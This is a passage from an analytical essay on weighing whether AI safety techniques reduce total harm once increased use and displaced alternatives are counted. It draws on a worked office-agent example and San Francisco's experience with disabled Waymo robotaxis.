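| Favourable | 0.4 | 110 | 30 | 50 |
| Central | 0.5 | 150 | 0 | 75 |
| Unfavourable | 0.7 | 170 | 0 | 119 |
| Central, with reviewed work protected | 0.5 | 110 | 40 | 63 |

The unfavourable case is bad enough to make a paired measure worth considering. One possibility is a rule that keeps the 40 million tasks under human review until agents can do them with no more than 0.2 units of harm per million. In the central case, this would reduce harm from 75 to 63 units while still letting agents take on the new tasks. If review costs $1 a task, the rule costs $40 million a year, or about $3.3 million for each unit of harm it prevents. The rule would be well worth that price if a unit of harm were as serious as a death, but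 not if it were as minor as a lost afternoon.

The example so far assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Now suppose that all the agents run on the same model, and that each year there is a 10% chance of a bad update that makes them fail together. At 100 million tasks, such a failure does 200 units of damage. If damage grows with the square of the number of tasks, because the people who fix problems get overwhelmed, a failure at 150 million tasks does 450 units. Including this risk, expected harm is 128 units before the technique and 120 after it, a reduction of 8 units rather than the 33 without the risk. If the chance of a bad update were above about 13%, the technique would increase expected harm.

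Protecting the reviewed work becomes much more valuable too. It would now prevent about 33 units of expected harm a year instead of 12.

The choice of baseline can also increase the technique's estimated benefit. If 25 million of the reviewed tasks would have moved to agents even without the technique, because agents are faster, harm without it would have been 125 × 1 + 15 × 0.2, or 128 units, leaving shared failures aside. The technique would then have prevented 53 units of harm rather than 33. The more confident someone is that agents will take over the work regardless, the stronger the case for making them safer.

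These totals don't include how hard a decision is to reverse, and a company that dismisses its reviewers can't quickly replace them. Keeping a fifth of the tasks under review would preserve some of the reviewers' skill and slightly reduce total harm, from 75 to 72.6. It would also give the company reviewed tasks to compare the agents with.

### Is this too much to ask?

The responses are hard to measure. San Francisco had emergency call records, bus reports and fire service logs, but still couldn't determine how much of the disruption the robotaxis had caused. A forecast made before the cars arrived would have been much less accurate.

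An evaluator often needs to know only whether the answer is above or below a threshold. Injury crashes from robotaxis would rise overall only after an enormous increase in driving, so a rough estimate of the increase is good enough. In the office example, use would have to more than double, which is far easier to imagine for software than for cars. Better measurement would be worth paying for in that case. A false impression of precision would also do the most damage there, so the evaluator should publish the range as well as the central figure.

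A more serious worry is that these demands could stall useful work. Suppose the company waits six months for a study before it introduces the technique. Harm continues at 108 units a year instead of 75, so the delay causes 16.5 units of extra harm. If the company then decides, because of the study, to protect the reviewed work, it prevents 12 units of harm a year and takes about 17 months to make up for the delay. It would do better to introduce the technique immediately and study its effects as it spreads, as long as it keeps its reviewers in the meantime. Waiting makes sense mainly when a mistake would be catastrophic or irreversible.

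It would also be perverse to demand such studies only from safety researchers. A feature that made the agents faster but no safer could attract the same 50 million tasks, which would raise harm from 108 to 150. Companies often release such features without anyone checking what they displace. If evaluators can examine only a few changes, they should start with these features.

Researchers can reasonably object that they don't decide how anyone uses their work, just as an engineer who improves a car's brakes has no say over bus timetables. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that once safety depends on context, responsibility becomes "extremely messy". They think developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from good ones, but see no legal tool that would make developers do this.

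A sensible division of labour would make each group responsible for what it knows about and can act on. Researchers can report how much a technique reduces harm, under which conditions, and whether they tested one agent or many. Developers know how much people use their agents and how quickly staff respond when something goes wrong. Governments control streets, licences and public services, so they should be responsible for what happens to the alternatives. Researchers who help a company decide whether to deploy an agent, or who advertise their technique as a reason to deploy it, take on more responsibility than those who only publish a method.

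San Francisco doesn't have that arrangement. State agencies license the cars that local firefighters have to move. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed and least empowered people in the field. At a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed that the city relied too much on first responders to remove the company's cars. But its representatives declined to say how many remote staff it had for each car or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

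### The cheapest evidence

Anyone evaluating a technique should do a break-even calculation first, because it takes little effort. If harm would rise only after an implausible increase in use, the evaluator can stop there, at least for harm that grows in proportion to use.

Evaluators can also use records that companies already keep. San Francisco wants robotaxi companies to disclose the number, duration and location of their stoppages. SFMTA says Waymo has given the state regulator detailed reports but claims they are confidential. Waymo has also argued that interpreting stoppages takes expert review, which is a reason to let the city's experts see the data, since a two-minute stop outside a fire station matters more than a ten-minute stop in a quiet street. For software agents, the equivalent records would show how many tasks agents do, how many a person checks, and how long an agent waits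 when it asks for help.

Usage records don't show what a system displaces, but evaluators can find out by asking users one extra question. Uber and Lyft riders in the California survey reported how they would otherwise have travelled. An office agent could similarly ask a small random sample of its users who or what would otherwise have done the task. The answers would be hypothetical and sometimes wrong, but much better than assuming that every task replaces a more dangerous one.

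For rare emergencies, San Francisco recommends tabletop exercises, in which the people responsible talk through an imagined disaster. The city also wants companies to update their emergency plans as their fleets grow. A tabletop exercise can reveal that 800 cars depend on one overloaded group of remote staff, though it can't predict how often a disaster will happen. A trial that gives a new safeguard to only some places or users costs more, but it is the only method here that can show with any confidence whether safety itself increases use.

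In San Francisco, some of the evidence that was easiest to get was available six months before the power cut. During another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting effective help. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.
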